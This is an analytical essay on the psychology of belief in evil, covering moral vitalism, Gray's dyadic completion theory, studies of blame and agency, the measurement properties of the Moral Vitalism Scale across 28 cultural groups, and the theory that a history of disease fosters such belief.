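Suppose a man who has been gentle for forty years attacks someone one morning. If onlookers think he has an evil essence, they should conclude that he was never really gentle, and that the evil was disguised or dormant. They will search his past for signs of it and will probably find some, such as a cold stare that an old classmate remembers. They can't explain well why he attacked on that particular morning, but they believe the danger is in him and that prison contains it.

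If people think an evil force entered a man who had seemed gentle, they can believe his gentleness was real until then. They would probably be less curious about his childhood than about whom he had met in the past week, what he had been dabbling in, and whether he had invited something in. They may pity him as partly a victim. In their view, locking him up would not stop the force from entering someone else, and the gentle man might come back if it ever left him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists both possession and fixed character among the conceptions of evildoers that can make isolation or execution seem the only response, but a possessed man could in principle be freed.

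Some reactions fit both beliefs. Refusing to sit in his seat on the bus is one, because people also treat a person's own essence as something that can rub off. A believer in essences can also explain the timing by saying that stress released what was already there. The most useful questions for telling the beliefs apart are whether he was ever truly gentle and whether the same thing could have happened to a good person. Someone who believes in an inborn evil essence should answer no to both, and someone who believes in an outside force should answer yes.

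Neither Webster and Saucier nor Bastian and colleagues presented participants with such a case. The closest evidence is the story of John's ten-dollar soul, which included a way for a force to enter but no villain. Belief in pure evil independently predicted almost nothing in that study. The matching test would describe a lifelong sadist and leave no way for a force to enter. Belief in pure evil should then predict how people explain the crime, and moral vitalism should add little to that prediction.

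The man on the bus is also a poor match for the villain in the questionnaire, who spends his life plotting, enjoys the pain he causes and is smug about it afterwards. Based on the wording alone, a person could agree with all 22 statements and still not think this weeping man is evil. Believers may not make that distinction in practice. *Demons are everywhere*, a set of sentencing experiments, compares a criminal who fits the stereotype with one who does not.

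## The view that belief in evil follows from perceiving harm

When a flood drowns a family, people may ask who did this to them, and some will answer God, the devil or a witch. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his collaborators think such answers come from the ordinary way people make moral judgements. People see suffering and look for someone who intended it, and if they find no human being, they settle on a being they can't see. Belief in evil powers would then be a product of moral judgement rather than its basis.

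In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people have a cognitive template of wrongdoing, in which one mind intends harm and another suffers it. They call this pair the moral dyad. A template is looser than a definition, so people recognise a hairless Chihuahua as a dog even though most picture dogs with fur. Similarly, people can condemn an act with no obvious victim, but the theory predicts that they will tend to see a victim anyway.

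The two roles call for different mental capacities. In a large survey that Gray and colleagues describe, people rated the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and other beings, and their ratings fell along two dimensions. Agency covers planning, self-control and thought, while experience covers feelings such as pain, hunger and pleasure. People held beings with more agency more responsible for their actions, and gave more rights to beings with more experience. They rated God high on agency and low on experience, which makes him a good candidate for the one who acts.

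Some of the evidence for the theory shows only that thoughts about minds affect moral judgement. When researchers in one experiment used magnetic stimulation to interfere with a brain region involved in thinking about other minds, participants gave less weight to what a person had intended and more to what had happened. Few people would dispute that intentions matter, but Gray and colleagues make the much stronger claim that people understand all moral transgressions as an intending agent causing suffering.

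If they are right, people who see only an agent or only a victim should infer the other, which Gray and colleagues call dyadic completion. There is some evidence that people infer a victim. PsyPost's *people attribute minds to robots and corpses that are targets of harm* describes five studies by Adrian Ward, Andrew Olsen and Daniel Wegner, in which participants attributed more mind to things that someone had harmed on purpose. The reverse case, in which people see a victim but no agent, is the important one for belief in evil forces.

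### A flood with and without an engineer

Suppose a family is camping below a dam when it gives way and drowns them. An engineer had skipped that week's inspection to go home early. Onlookers see that the family suffered, look for an agent to blame, and find the engineer. He doesn't quite fit that role, because he was careless but meant nobody any harm, so the theory predicts that they will see him as more callous than he was. If he had left early to buy cocaine, they would probably blame him even more. In an experiment that Gray and colleagues cite, people blamed a driver more for running a stop sign when he was hurrying home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present.

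If the river bursts its banks after heavy rain, with no engineer involved, the family suffers just as much, but no human fits the role of agent, so people look for a non-human one. God and the devil can both control water and make plans, and the devil also has a motive. Once people have settled on one of them, they see the flood as an act, such as a punishment or an attack, rather than a misfortune. Belief in an evil power comes in only at this last step.

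Gray and Wegner tested a very similar case in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010). Participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water rose. In some versions the flood only ruined lunch, and in others it drowned the family. The researchers also varied whether a malicious dam worker had caused the flood or the story gave no human cause. Participants attributed the event to God most when the family died and no person was to blame. Dyadic completion predicts this, because people have little reason to look for an agent behind a ruined lunch, and the dam worker already fills that role when he is in the story.

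In the same paper, Gray and Wegner compared the American states on an index of suffering that included infant mortality, cancer deaths and violent crime. States with more suffering had more believers in God, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. I put much less weight on this result than on the experiment. The states also differ in their religious history, and a correlation between states doesn't show that the people who suffer are the ones who believe.

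A different limitation of the experiment is that it measured how far people held God responsible, and most Americans already believed in God before they read about the picnic. Someone who doesn't believe in witches is unlikely to start believing in them because of a flood. Dyadic completion can explain when people turn to an unseen agent, but it explains less well why they believed in that agent in the first place. The study also asked about God, whom most believers think of as good, rather than about a force of evil.

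### Unfair offers and losing bets

People seem to look for an outside agent more often when things go badly. The psychologist Carey Morewedge tested this with games involving money in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency* (2009). The first two experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. Participants judged whether the proposer was a human or a computer. They guessed human more often after an unusually stingy offer than after an unusually generous one. This remained true when the human proposers had no money at stake, so participants weren't simply reasoning that people are greedier than computers.

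In two further experiments, participants placed bets that another person, who had nothing to gain either way, might have influenced. Participants knew that winning and losing were equally likely, but they were still more inclined to think the other person had influenced the result when they lost than when they won.

Morewedge thinks people would rather explain an event by an intention than by pure chance, and that they take the credit for good outcomes themselves. His example, in Carnegie Mellon University's *When Bad Things Happen*, is the Boston Red Sox, whose supporters blamed a curse when the team went 86 years without a baseball championship. When the team won, the supporters credited the players.

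The gambling result can also be read in a way that is less friendly to Gray. Let p be the chance, in a player's mind before the bet, that the other person will interfere, and let q be the chance that an interfering person makes the player lose. After a loss, the player should put the probability of interference at

P(interference | loss) = p × q / (p × q + (1 − p) × ½)

If the other person is impartial, q is ½ and the probability of interference is just p, so a loss should arouse no more suspicion than a win. But suppose the player suspects that people who meddle tend to act out of spite, and sets q at .8. With p at .5 (both numbers are invented), the probability of interference is about .62 after a loss and .29 after a win. This player expected a hostile agent before losing anything, and the loss only makes him surer that the agent acted.

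People may have this expectation very early, if they have it at all. In two experiments reported in *Agency Attribution in Infancy* (Hamlin and Baron, 2014), six-month-old babies treated a mechanical claw as an agent when it caused a bad outcome but not when it caused a good one. Babies that young have not been taught about the devil, so the result supports Gray's view that people look for an agent before they learn any doctrine about who the agent is. But treating a claw as an agent is very different from believing that evil is a force in the world, and the agents in Morewedge's experiments were ordinary people rather than evil forces.

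### Why there was a careless engineer

Rudnev and colleagues accept that moral vitalism overlaps with dyadic completion, since both concern how people make sense of harm. But they argue that people want to know more than who caused the harm and who suffered it, and this applies even when a careless engineer causes the flood. The engineer is then the agent and the family are the victims, so Gray's template has no role left to fill. A grieving relative can still ask why the one careless engineer was on duty that week, and why it was her sister's tent below the dam. A moral vitalist can say that evil was at work in the engineer, or that it brought him and the family together.

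The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions about the same story. If people bring in unseen powers to fill an empty role, they should mostly stop once they have a culprit. If they use those powers to explain culprits, they should go on mentioning them, and might do so most for the worst culprits. Gray and Wegner's result favours the first prediction, because people blamed God less when the story included the dam worker. But a believer who thinks that God is good has little reason to blame God for a malicious man, and might readily blame the devil. An experiment that asked about evil forces would test the reply more fairly.

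### Is impurity a kind of harm?

Supporters of moral foundations theory, the best known of whom is the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, disagree with Gray for another reason. They think people have several separate moral concerns, including purity. A person may condemn incest between consenting adult siblings, or sex with a corpse, because it seems defiling, even when the story she is given rules out injury. If she then says that somebody could get hurt, Haidt would call this a justification she found afterwards.

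The dispute matters here because Rudnev and colleagues think purity is probably the moral foundation closest to moral vitalism, since both involve contagion. If purity is a concern separate from harm, people can fear moral pollution without first perceiving a victim.

Gray and his collaborators reply that researchers assumed these acts were harmless, whereas participants see plenty of harm in them. They add that people may be reacting partly to how bizarre the stories are. This seems a fair criticism of the stories about corpses. It works less well against *When Ignorance Is No Excuse* (2011), in which Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that intentions matter less in judgements of purity than in judgements of harm. Participants judged accidental harm less wrong than accidental incest, in which the couple did not know that they were related. Gray's template needs an agent who intends something,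 and the couple intended nothing wrong. A contaminant can affect people who touch it unknowingly, and a moral vitalist would expect the same of evil.

Gray has since defended a broad version of his theory. In *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (2025), he and Samuel Pratt argue that people everywhere build their perceptions of harm from intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects what they perceive. On this view, values such as purity rest on what people in a particular culture see as harmful. A conservative Christian, for example, may believe that a lustful film damages the soul of anyone who watches it, and so see the viewer as a victim.

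The broad version can account for the story of John, who sold his soul to the devil for a ten-dollar bet in the study by Bastian and colleagues. People who thought the bet dangerous could have seen the devil as the agent and John as the victim. But they could see this only if they already believed in a devil, or something like one, and in a soul he could take. Someone who believed in neither would think John had simply gained ten dollars. So the more kinds of spiritual damage Gray counts as harm, the more his explanation relies on beliefs that people held before they perceived harm. It also becomes hard to say what would refute his explanation, because almost anything people condemn can be described as bad for somebody's soul.

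### Is a mugger a good planner?

Gray's theory also includes moral typecasting, the claim that people who do great good or great harm come to seem high in agency and low in the capacity to suffer, while victims come to seem the opposite. This would explain why people think heroes can bear more pain. If the claim is right, a murderer should also seem very good at planning and self-control.

Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, found otherwise in six studies. In the first, 60 Americans read about a 23-year-old called John. One group read that he mugged people at night, left them injured and cheated on his girlfriend. Another read that he gave people food and shelter and was loyal to his girlfriend, and a third read only that he worked in retail. Everyone rated John on seven mental capacities, such as the ability to plan and work towards goals. Participants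 saw less agency in the mugger than in the shop worker or the charitable John. Later studies found the same pattern with a harmful corporation, and still found it after controlling for how likeable John was.

Earlier support for typecasting came from studies that asked whether people had acted intentionally and deserved blame or praise. Khamitov and colleagues point out that someone can act intentionally, and deserve blame, without much reasoning or self-control. That is a good objection, but their own measure is also open to one, because it comes from a survey that counts self-control and morality among the capacities that make up agency. A man who mugs strangers and cheats on his girlfriend will score low on both, whatever people think of his intelligence. In the second study, the researchers also measured how active and tenacious each person seemed, and harmful people scored lower on that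 too.

These results count against typecasting more than against the template. The template requires only that the mugger meant to hurt someone, and nobody doubted that he did. But the results fit poorly with a theory in which people perceive evil by perceiving a powerful mind. They may fit moral vitalism better, because if a wrongdoer seems to have little control over himself, people have more reason to think that something else was in control. Khamitov and colleagues didn't ask about this, and their participants may just have thought that John was stupid.

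The fifth study tested two explanations for why people deny agency to wrongdoers. They might do it to feel easier about punishing them, or they might infer a lack of agency from the behaviour, for instance because hurting people for fun seems irrational. The inference mattered more. This is also a problem for the character account, whose typical villain hurts people for fun but is supposed to be a cunning schemer.

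### Four signs of evil

Gray's template covers everything from petty theft to genocide, so it needs a way to distinguish evil from ordinary wrongdoing. Govrin (2018), in *The Cognition of Severe Moral Failure*, thinks that the simplest criterion, the amount of harm, misses the difference. He also starts from a dyad watched by an observer, but models it on a parent and a dependent child. In his view, babies learn in their first year how a strong person should treat a weak one, and later judge wrongs by that expectation.

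Govrin proposes that people see evil when an act resembles a prototype with four features. The perpetrator is far stronger than the victim. He seems to know that the victim is helpless, and either doesn't care or attacks for that very reason. The observer cannot make sense of his motives. Afterwards he shows no remorse, so he and the observer still see the act in incompatible ways. Govrin illustrates the first feature with a shooting. A man who shoots a child in the head seems evil at once, but the judgement becomes less certain if he shoots an armed policeman, and less certain still if a five-year-old fires the gun.

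Govrin considers the attitude to the victim the most important feature, and cites experiments by Gromet and colleagues about a worker who is badly injured in an accident. When a colleague was pleased about it and had nothing to gain, about 75 per cent of participants judged his response evil. Most did not judge it evil when he was pleased because he would now get a promotion that both men had wanted. The colleague hadn't caused the accident, so no harmful act connected him to the victim. Gray could answer that people imagine what such a man might do if he had the chance. But the result seems to give more support to the character account, which holds that enjoying other people's pain is enough for someone to be judged evil.

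Of Govrin's four features, the observer's failure to understand the perpetrator comes closest to moral vitalism. Govrin suggests that people normally understand others by imagining themselves in the same position, and that they can't do this with someone who tortures a child. A psychologist's explanation of the torturer's upbringing may leave them baffled even if it is correct. They might then attribute the act to an evil force, though this extends Govrin's idea and he doesn't argue it himself. All four features describe a perpetrator and how he appears to an observer, so they don't apply to the flood.

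Govrin also thinks that observers are almost always wrong about what was in the perpetrator's mind, because many perpetrators believe they are answering a provocation. He compares the error to an oversensitive smoke detector, which gives false alarms but rarely misses a fire. His paper is a proposal and doesn't test these claims. One of his examples runs against the order of events in Gray's theory, because it suggests that a judgement about who was evil can change how the harm looks. Someone who hears that bombers have killed thousands of civilians in a beautiful old city will see helpless victims, but may see them differently after learning that the city was Dresden and the victims were citizens of Nazi Germany, even though the number of dead is the same.

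### Before and after a disaster

The harm account and moral vitalism differ most clearly in how the belief should relate to perceived harm over time. If belief in moral forces is a way of completing the dyad, it should rise after harm that nobody can explain, and less so when there is a culprit. If the belief comes first, people's earlier scores on the Moral Vitalism Scale should predict what they later see as harmful, including acts like John's bet that other people find harmless.

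Researchers could use floods to test whether perceiving harm leads to belief in evil. They would give the moral vitalism scale to people in many towns, and would have to survey the same people again after some of the towns had flooded. Gray's theory predicts that scores would rise more in towns where rain alone caused the flood than in towns where an inquiry had blamed a negligent engineer. Rudnev and colleagues have suggested studying whether places with frequent natural disasters have more moral vitalists, but comparing places would not show whether the disasters came before the belief.

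Both predictions could be right. Later versions of Gray's theory allow influence in both directions, so that perceived harm makes an act seem wrong and seeing it as wrong makes it seem more harmful. A flood might strengthen a belief that some survivors had held since childhood, and that belief might then lead them to see danger in a séance. A town where belief scores stayed the same after a flood, and where only people who already believed in evil forces thought that one had sent the water, would count against Gray's view.

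## Whether belief in moral forces is a separate belief

A survey of flooded towns would test Gray's theory only if the Moral Vitalism Scale measures belief in forces. People might score high for other reasons, such as being religious, thinking that some people are purely evil, or tending to agree with any questionnaire item. Bastian and colleagues examined the first two possibilities in the 2015 paper that introduced the scale, but did much less to address the third.

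### Sixteen statements cut to five

In the first step, 615 Australian undergraduates rated an initial set of 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Some statements described good and evil as forces that cause events, or as parts of nature. Others described them as human inventions, or dealt with whether something can be good and evil at once.

Factor analysis showed three clusters, or factors, in the answers: belief in moral forces, belief that good and evil are human constructions, and belief that good and evil exclude each other. Four statements fitted none of them. The researchers kept the five statements most closely tied to the first factor.

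Belief in forces had almost no correlation with the belief that good and evil exclude each other, so a moral vitalist can still think that something is both good and evil. It correlated more strongly with the factor about whether good and evil are human constructions (r = .56), presumably because people who believe in the forces tend to deny that humans invented good and evil. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a high score reflects belief in forces and how much reflects only the conviction that morality is real.

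The table paraphrases the five statements. The loading shows how closely the Australian students' answers to a statement followed what their answers to all five had in common, with 1 as the maximum. The means come from Rudnev and colleagues' later survey of 28 cultural groups.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Loading | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Forces of good and evil underlie this world | .86 | 3.76 |
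| One or other of these forces causes most events today | .85 | 3.15 |
| These forces often move people to act | .84 | 3.62 |
| People should be aware of the good and evil around them | .69 | 4.57 |
| Good and evil are part of the natural world | .66 | 3.87 |

The last two statements don't mention forces. A philosopher who thinks torture is objectively wrong could agree with both without believing that evil makes anyone do anything. If she gave each of them a 6 and each statement about forces a 2, her score would be 3.6, just above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. She would count as a very mild moral vitalist even though she had rejected every statement about forces. These two statements also had the lowest loadings of the five, even in the sample that the researchers used to choose them.

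The researchers then gave the five statements to 634 Spanish undergraduates. A single-factor model fitted their answers, though only just on one measure of misfit, the RMSEA, which was .079 when the limit is often set at .08. Three months later, 141 of the students answered again, and their two sets of scores correlated at .73, so the scores are fairly stable.

### Close to the midpoint

On average, the students in the 28 groups leaned slightly towards agreeing that the forces exist (3.76) and slightly towards denying that they cause most events (3.15). Moral vitalism requires believing that the forces exist and that they cause things to happen, but a person could think that evil causes some events without thinking that it causes most. The milder causal statement, that the forces often motivate behaviour, had a mean of 3.62. The three statements about forces average 3.51, almost exactly the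 midpoint, and the other two statements raise the average for the whole scale to 3.79.

The students also disagreed widely. The standard deviation for the statement that the forces exist was 1.66, close to the 1.71 it would have been if equal numbers had chosen each of the six answers. So the mean of 3.76 doesn't show that the typical student was mildly convinced, or what proportion of students believed in the forces.

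These figures are even weaker evidence about people in general. The students' average age was 22.6, and about 65 per cent were women. Rudnev and colleagues found them through professional networks, asking researchers in each place for 80 to 100 respondents. No sample came from Africa or South Asia, and the students in Hong Kong and Singapore answered in English.

In *Understanding Unbelief*, Bullivant, Farias and colleagues (2019) put the first of the scale's five statements, word for word, to a wider public, using online samples in Brazil, China, Denmark, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set quotas for age, sex and region, and recruited mainly atheists and agnostics, with a smaller sample of the general population for comparison. Belief in underlying forces of good and evil was one of the three supernatural beliefs that atheists and agnostics endorsed most, along with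 belief in a universal spirit or life force and the belief that most important events in life happen for a reason.

Premier's *Does a new study show all atheists are searching for Christ* reports that almost a third of the atheists and 45 per cent of the agnostics in the study believed in forces of good and evil. The article doesn't say which countries these percentages cover, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that most atheists don't believe in such forces, but that people can stop believing in God and still believe in them.

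### Four per cent or thirty-two

The correlation between religiosity and moral vitalism has differed widely between countries in questionnaire studies. Among the Spanish students it was .20, which is 4 per cent shared variance. Among 202 Americans whom Bastian and colleagues recruited online and asked the same questions about religiosity, it was .57, or 32 per cent. The devil may be more prominent in American religion, but two samples are too few to establish whether that explains the difference. The claim that moral vitalism is distinct from religion is therefore better supported in Spain than in the United States, where the researchers ran their studies of possession and impure thoughts.

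The Spanish students' scores correlated more strongly with the "need to evaluate", a tendency to form opinions about everything (r = .31), than with religiosity. Their correlations with right-wing authoritarianism (.21), social conservatism (.20) and a preference for order and structure (.16) were also small.

The best evidence on overlap comes from the 223 Americans who read about the ten-dollar soul and the séance. Their scores on the five belief questionnaires correlated as follows.

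| | Moral vitalism | Fundamentalism | Intrinsic religiosity | Pure good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious fundamentalism | .66 | | | |
| Intrinsic religiosity | .60 | .87 | | |
| Belief in pure good | .47 | .27 | .34 | |
| Belief in pure evil | .61 | .45 | .34 | .36 |

The Moral Vitalism Scale's correlation of .66 with fundamentalism is high, but lower than the .87 correlation between the two measures of religion. If the scale were just another measure of religion, we would expect its correlations with them to be about as high. Random error can't explain the gap, because all three questionnaires had high internal consistency (alphas between .89 and .97).

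The correlation of .61 with belief in pure evil is more awkward, because much of the case for moral vitalism rests on the difference between forces and persons. People who believe in evil forces also tend to believe in evil persons. Rudnev and colleagues call the two constructs "relatively distinct", but .61 is a high correlation for constructs described that way. The better evidence for separating them is that only moral vitalism still predicted fears of possession when the researchers held the other beliefs constant.

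A rough calculation from the table suggests that a regression on the other four measures would account for about 61 per cent of the variance in moral vitalism. The scale's alpha of .94 suggests that another 6 per cent or so is random error. Neither religion nor belief in good and evil persons explains the remaining third or so. Belief in forces could account for all of it, but so could other things the researchers didn't measure, such as a belief in ghosts.

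The 202 Americans also took a test of analytic thinking, made up of three problems with tempting wrong answers. People with higher moral vitalism scores solved fewer of the problems (r = −.27), as did more religious people (r = −.22). The weight for moral vitalism is still about −.21 with religiosity held constant, while the weight for religiosity falls to about −.10 with moral vitalism held constant. This gives some support for treating moral vitalism and religiosity as separate, though it rests on three problems and one sample.

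Bastian and colleagues predicted that moral vitalism would be unrelated to cognitive ability, and the correlation was only −.10. They measured ability indirectly, by asking people which items of general knowledge they recognised and deducting credit for recognising items the researchers had made up. Religiosity correlated with this measure at −.21. But the confidence interval for moral vitalism runs from −.24 to .04, which includes −.21, so the data don't show that moral vitalism and religiosity relate differently to cognitive ability.

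The atheists in the six-country survey show that belief in moral forces doesn't require belief in God. They don't prove that it is separate from religion, because many of them held other supernatural beliefs too. Bullivant and colleagues asked about ten, including astrology, karma and life after death. Only about a third of American atheists, and fewer than one in ten Chinese atheists, rejected all ten. An atheist who agrees that there are forces of good and evil may be open to unseen powers of every kind, with no special belief about morality.

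To test whether the Moral Vitalism Scale measures more than religion, researchers could recruit people who have neither a religion nor a belief in God. Selecting for disbelief alone would not be enough, since 28 per cent of Danish atheists and agnostics call themselves Christians. Participants would complete the scale, along with questionnaires on belief in pure evil and on supernatural beliefs unrelated to morality, such as astrology. Some weeks later, the researchers would offer each of them a free night in a hotel, with extra money for taking a room where someone had died. Half would be told that the death was an accident, and half that it was a murder. Moral vitalism should predict turning down the money for the murder room but not for the accident room, even after controlling for the other beliefs. If it predicted nothing among people without religion, the scale's results in religious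 samples would probably be due to religion.

### The same belief in 28 groups?

A scale can work in Australia and Spain and still measure something else in Indonesia. Rudnev and colleagues tested this with the answers of more than 3,100 students, who completed the scale in their own language or in English. The tests treat a student's answer to each statement as

answer = intercept + loading × belief + error

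The intercept is the answer someone at a fixed level of belief would give, and the loading is how much the answer rises as belief rises. Suppose the word for "evil" sounds old-fashioned in Finnish but ordinary in Indonesian. A Finn and an Indonesian with the same level of belief might then answer 3 and 4. The intercepts would differ, and researchers comparing the two countries' averages would mistake a difference in wording for a difference in belief.

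Measurement invariance means that a scale measures the same thing in the same way in every group, and it comes in degrees. Metric invariance requires the loadings to be the same in every group, which allows researchers to compare correlations across countries. Scalar invariance also requires the intercepts to be the same, and researchers need it before they can compare averages.

Both need a model that fits every group, but the simplest one, in which a single belief explains all five answers, did not fit well enough even when the researchers pooled all the students. They therefore allowed the answers to some statements to correlate for reasons other than the belief. They first linked the statement about being aware of good and evil with the one about good and evil in nature. These are the two statements that don't mention forces, which is another sign that they measure something slightly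 different.

The scale did poorly on the exact tests. Researchers usually reject the stricter model if it lowers one measure of fit, the CFI, by more than .01 or raises another, the RMSEA, by more than .015. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI from .992 to .947 and raised the RMSEA from .066 to .113, so full metric invariance failed. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered the CFI to .810 and raised the RMSEA to .172. When the loadings of two statements could vary between groups, the changes in fit were close to the limits, and the researchers accepted this as partial metric invariance, but no model with equal intercepts passed.

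The researchers then used a less strict, Bayesian method. An exact test checks whether the differences between groups are zero, which they hardly ever are across 28 groups and many languages. The approximate method checks whether the data fit a prior assumption that the differences are small. Here, the researchers assumed that most loadings and intercepts would differ by less than about .20. The loadings passed, but the intercepts again failed. The model became acceptable only when the researchers allowed much larger differences, of up to about .63, in the intercepts of three of the five statements. Even then it passed narrowly, scoring .066 on a test where anything under .05 fails.

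The comparison of national averages depends mainly on two statements, that forces of good and evil exist and that they often motivate behaviour. Both are about forces, so they fit the definition of moral vitalism. But Rudnev and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the scale measures moral vitalism with the same precision in very different cultures, because they describe the evidence for scalar invariance as weak in their own list of limitations.

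They picked Japan at random, set its average at zero, and expressed the other averages as distances from it. These distances aren't points on the scale from 1 to 6. Indonesia came first at .32, followed by the United States (.16), Turkey (.04) and Japan. Northern Cyprus, Hong Kong, Singapore, China and Taiwan were close behind. Mexico (−1.63) and the United Kingdom (−1.88) were further down, and Germany (−5.06) and Finland (−5.09) came last.

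The order at the top means little, because the uncertainty about Indonesia's figure is larger than its lead over Japan. The gap between the top and bottom is much too large to be sampling error. It also hardly depends on the choice of model, since even the exact model, which fitted badly, produced averages that correlated with the final ones at .99. *Explaining illness with evil* links higher scores to a history of more infectious disease, so the ranking bears on where the belief comes from.

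If the ranking is right, it is some of the best evidence that moral vitalism is distinct from religiosity. Students in Poland, Greece and Brazil scored lower than students in the United Kingdom, and much lower than students in China. In 2015, Bastian and colleagues suggested that the belief might be weaker in very secular places and in places with many Buddhists. Finland's score fits that suggestion, but Japan's and Taiwan's don't.

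### The habit of saying yes

The ranking could also reflect how readily students in different countries agree with statements in general, since agreeing with any of the five raises the score. Tests of invariance might not detect this, because a habit of agreeing that raises every answer by the same amount looks just like a stronger belief.

Questionnaires usually guard against people who agree with everything by including statements that believers should reject, so that such people score in the middle. The students in the 28 groups rated three such statements, including one that good and evil are human constructions. These statements formed a separate factor in the pooled data, but the two-factor model failed in many of the individual groups, where the samples were small. Rudnev and colleagues dropped all three statements, which made the remaining tests possible but removed the protection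 against people who agree with everything.

They suggest that this may not be a problem, because the scale predicted other judgements in the 2015 studies even without such statements. This is only partly reassuring, because most of those judgements were also ratings and so open to the same habit.

Some of the country scores are also hard to reconcile with the survey of atheists and agnostics. Bullivant and colleagues found that, among atheists in six countries, those in Japan were the least inclined to supernatural beliefs and those in Brazil and China the most. In the student ranking, Japan is far above Brazil. The surveys differ too much for this to count as a contradiction, since one covers ten beliefs among atheists and the other covers only belief in moral forces among students. But the student samples are weak evidence of a difference between Japan and Brazil, because they consist of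 154 students in Nagoya, only 13 per cent of them women, and 111 students in Vitória.

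## Whether the belief comes from a history of disease

In the survey of 28 groups, students in Indonesia, China and Japan believed more strongly in forces of good and evil than students in Germany and Finland. In *Explaining illness with evil* (2019), Bastian, Vauclair and colleagues suggest that disease explains the difference. They argue that before anyone knew about germs, belief in a contagious evil helped people avoid infection, so the belief became strongest where infection was common.

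The researchers call moral vitalism "functionally equivalent" to germ theory because evil, like a germ, is supposed to get inside a person and then pass to others. If a fever kills a family in a village where nobody has heard of bacteria, the neighbours may decide that something evil has got into the house. They then stop visiting, leave the dead family's blankets where they are, and keep their children away from anyone who nursed the sick. A doctor might have advised much the same precautions, even though the neighbours are wrong about the cause.

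People also avoid some infections without any theory of disease, as when they recoil from open sores and rotten meat. Such reactions help keep germs from entering the body, and psychologists call them the behavioural immune system. Some psychologists include social attitudes in it. Strangers may carry germs to which local people have no resistance, so wariness of strangers could prevent infection. Respect for tradition could too, if an old rule about cooking meat protects people who no longer know the reason for it. The claim that these attitudes are stronger where infectious disease was common is called pathogen-stress or parasite-stress theory.

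Bastian and Vauclair's team add a belief to this system, arguing that people detect a threat better when they have a theory about it. Disgust may keep someone away from a man covered in sores. Someone who believes that evil passes between people who live together also has a reason to avoid a man who looks healthy and provokes no disgust, but whose brother died of plague yesterday.

The researchers also suggest why the belief outlived the discovery of germs. Parents can learn from germ theory how their daughter caught measles, but not why she died and her brother recovered. Children also learn beliefs from their parents, so a belief can persist long after it has stopped being useful.

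### Curses in 186 societies

Study 1 used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a database of 186 societies that anthropologists have described in detail. Other researchers had already rated each society from 1 to 8 for the evil eye, the idea that a malevolent glare can bring misfortune on someone. They had also rated most of the societies from 1 to 4 for how far people blamed illness on witchcraft. Bastian, Vauclair and colleagues compared these ratings with historical pathogen prevalence, an index of how common serious infectious diseases once were in a region. The version they used covered ten pathogens and relied mainly on maps from the mid-twentieth century.

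They report that the index correlated at .24 with belief in the evil eye and at .57 with belief in witchcraft. The second figure appears to be a mistake, because in the supplement to *Explaining illness with evil*, .57 is the correlation between witchcraft and the evil eye, while the correlation between witchcraft and disease is .32. The regressions there also fit .32 better. If .32 is right, a history of disease shares about 10 per cent of its variance with belief in witchcraft, instead of nearly a third.

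Belief in witchcraft or the evil eye is not quite the same as moral vitalism. The anthropologist who rated the societies for witchcraft defined witches as people with a special power and a propensity for evil, which sounds more like a belief in evil people than in a force that exists apart from them. Bastian, Vauclair and colleagues answer that witches are believed to channel evil spirits. The evil eye is also a poor model of an epidemic, because the victim of a glare doesn't pass the harm on to the next person.

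The database's other explanations of illness fit the theory less well. Sorcery can include sending a spirit to possess someone's body, which resembles infection, but societies with more disease relied on it slightly less (r = −.19). They also relied less on contagion (−.18) and more on fate (.22), although believing in fate doesn't help people identify whom to avoid. The researchers argue that only witchcraft refers specifically to channelling evil, and that their theory is about evil, not spirits in general. This is consistent with their theory, but it means that only two of the many beliefs in the database support it.

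### The devil in 46 countries

Study 2 used the World Values Survey, which asked people in the late 1990s whether they believed in the devil. The usable data covered about 58,000 people in 46 countries. The proportion of believers in a country correlated with its historical pathogen prevalence at .52.

A correlation between countries can mislead if, say, the countries with more disease also have older or more religious populations. Ordinary regression can adjust for age and religiosity, but if it treats all 58,000 people as separate cases, it will greatly overstate how much is known about disease, because everyone in a country has the same disease score. Multilevel regression deals with both problems. In simplified form, the model is

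belief = a + b × country's disease history + c × person's characteristics + country remainder + person remainder

The country remainder covers whatever else makes people in different countries differ, such as Poles and Turks. With it included, the precision of b depends mostly on the number of countries. The researchers also let c vary by country, so that religiosity could matter more in some than in others. The model for belief in the devil predicts the odds of a "yes", since people answered yes or no.

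With individual characteristics held constant, each extra point on the disease index multiplied the odds of believing in the devil by 1.74. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of believing would have about a 63 per cent chance in a country one point higher. One point is a large difference, since the 28 countries in Study 3 span only about two points.

The devil is more prominent in some religions than in others, which could explain part of the result. The researchers controlled for how important religion was to each person but not for which religion they followed. A devout Buddhist and a devout Baptist could therefore get the same religiosity score, although the Baptist has heard much more about Satan.

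### The scale in 28 countries

Study 3 used 3,131 students' answers to the Moral Vitalism Scale itself. Countries with more historical disease had higher average scores (r = .50). The link remained when the researchers controlled for the students' age, sex, religion and politics. But about three-quarters of the variation in scores was between students in the same country, which a national history of disease can't explain. Judging by the published variances, disease accounts for perhaps 5 or 6 per cent of the total variation in scores.

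Some countries don't fit the pattern. American students averaged 4.58 on the scale and Brazilian students only 3.37, although the United States has one of the lowest disease scores in the sample and Brazil has the second highest. These averages are hard to compare, because the scale failed the strict tests of comparability across countries. The researchers repeated the main analysis without one problematic statement and got nearly the same result.

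The researchers then tested whether moral vitalism could explain why people in countries with more disease hold more conservative values, such as honouring their elders. Disease history predicted these values (B = .197). The indirect effect of disease history on these values through moral vitalism was .259, and the researchers conclude that the belief accounts for the link.

The published figures for this analysis don't add up. The direct and indirect effects should sum to the total effect, but the paper gives the direct effect as .074, which would make the total .333 rather than the reported .197. A missing minus sign before .074 would explain most of the discrepancy.

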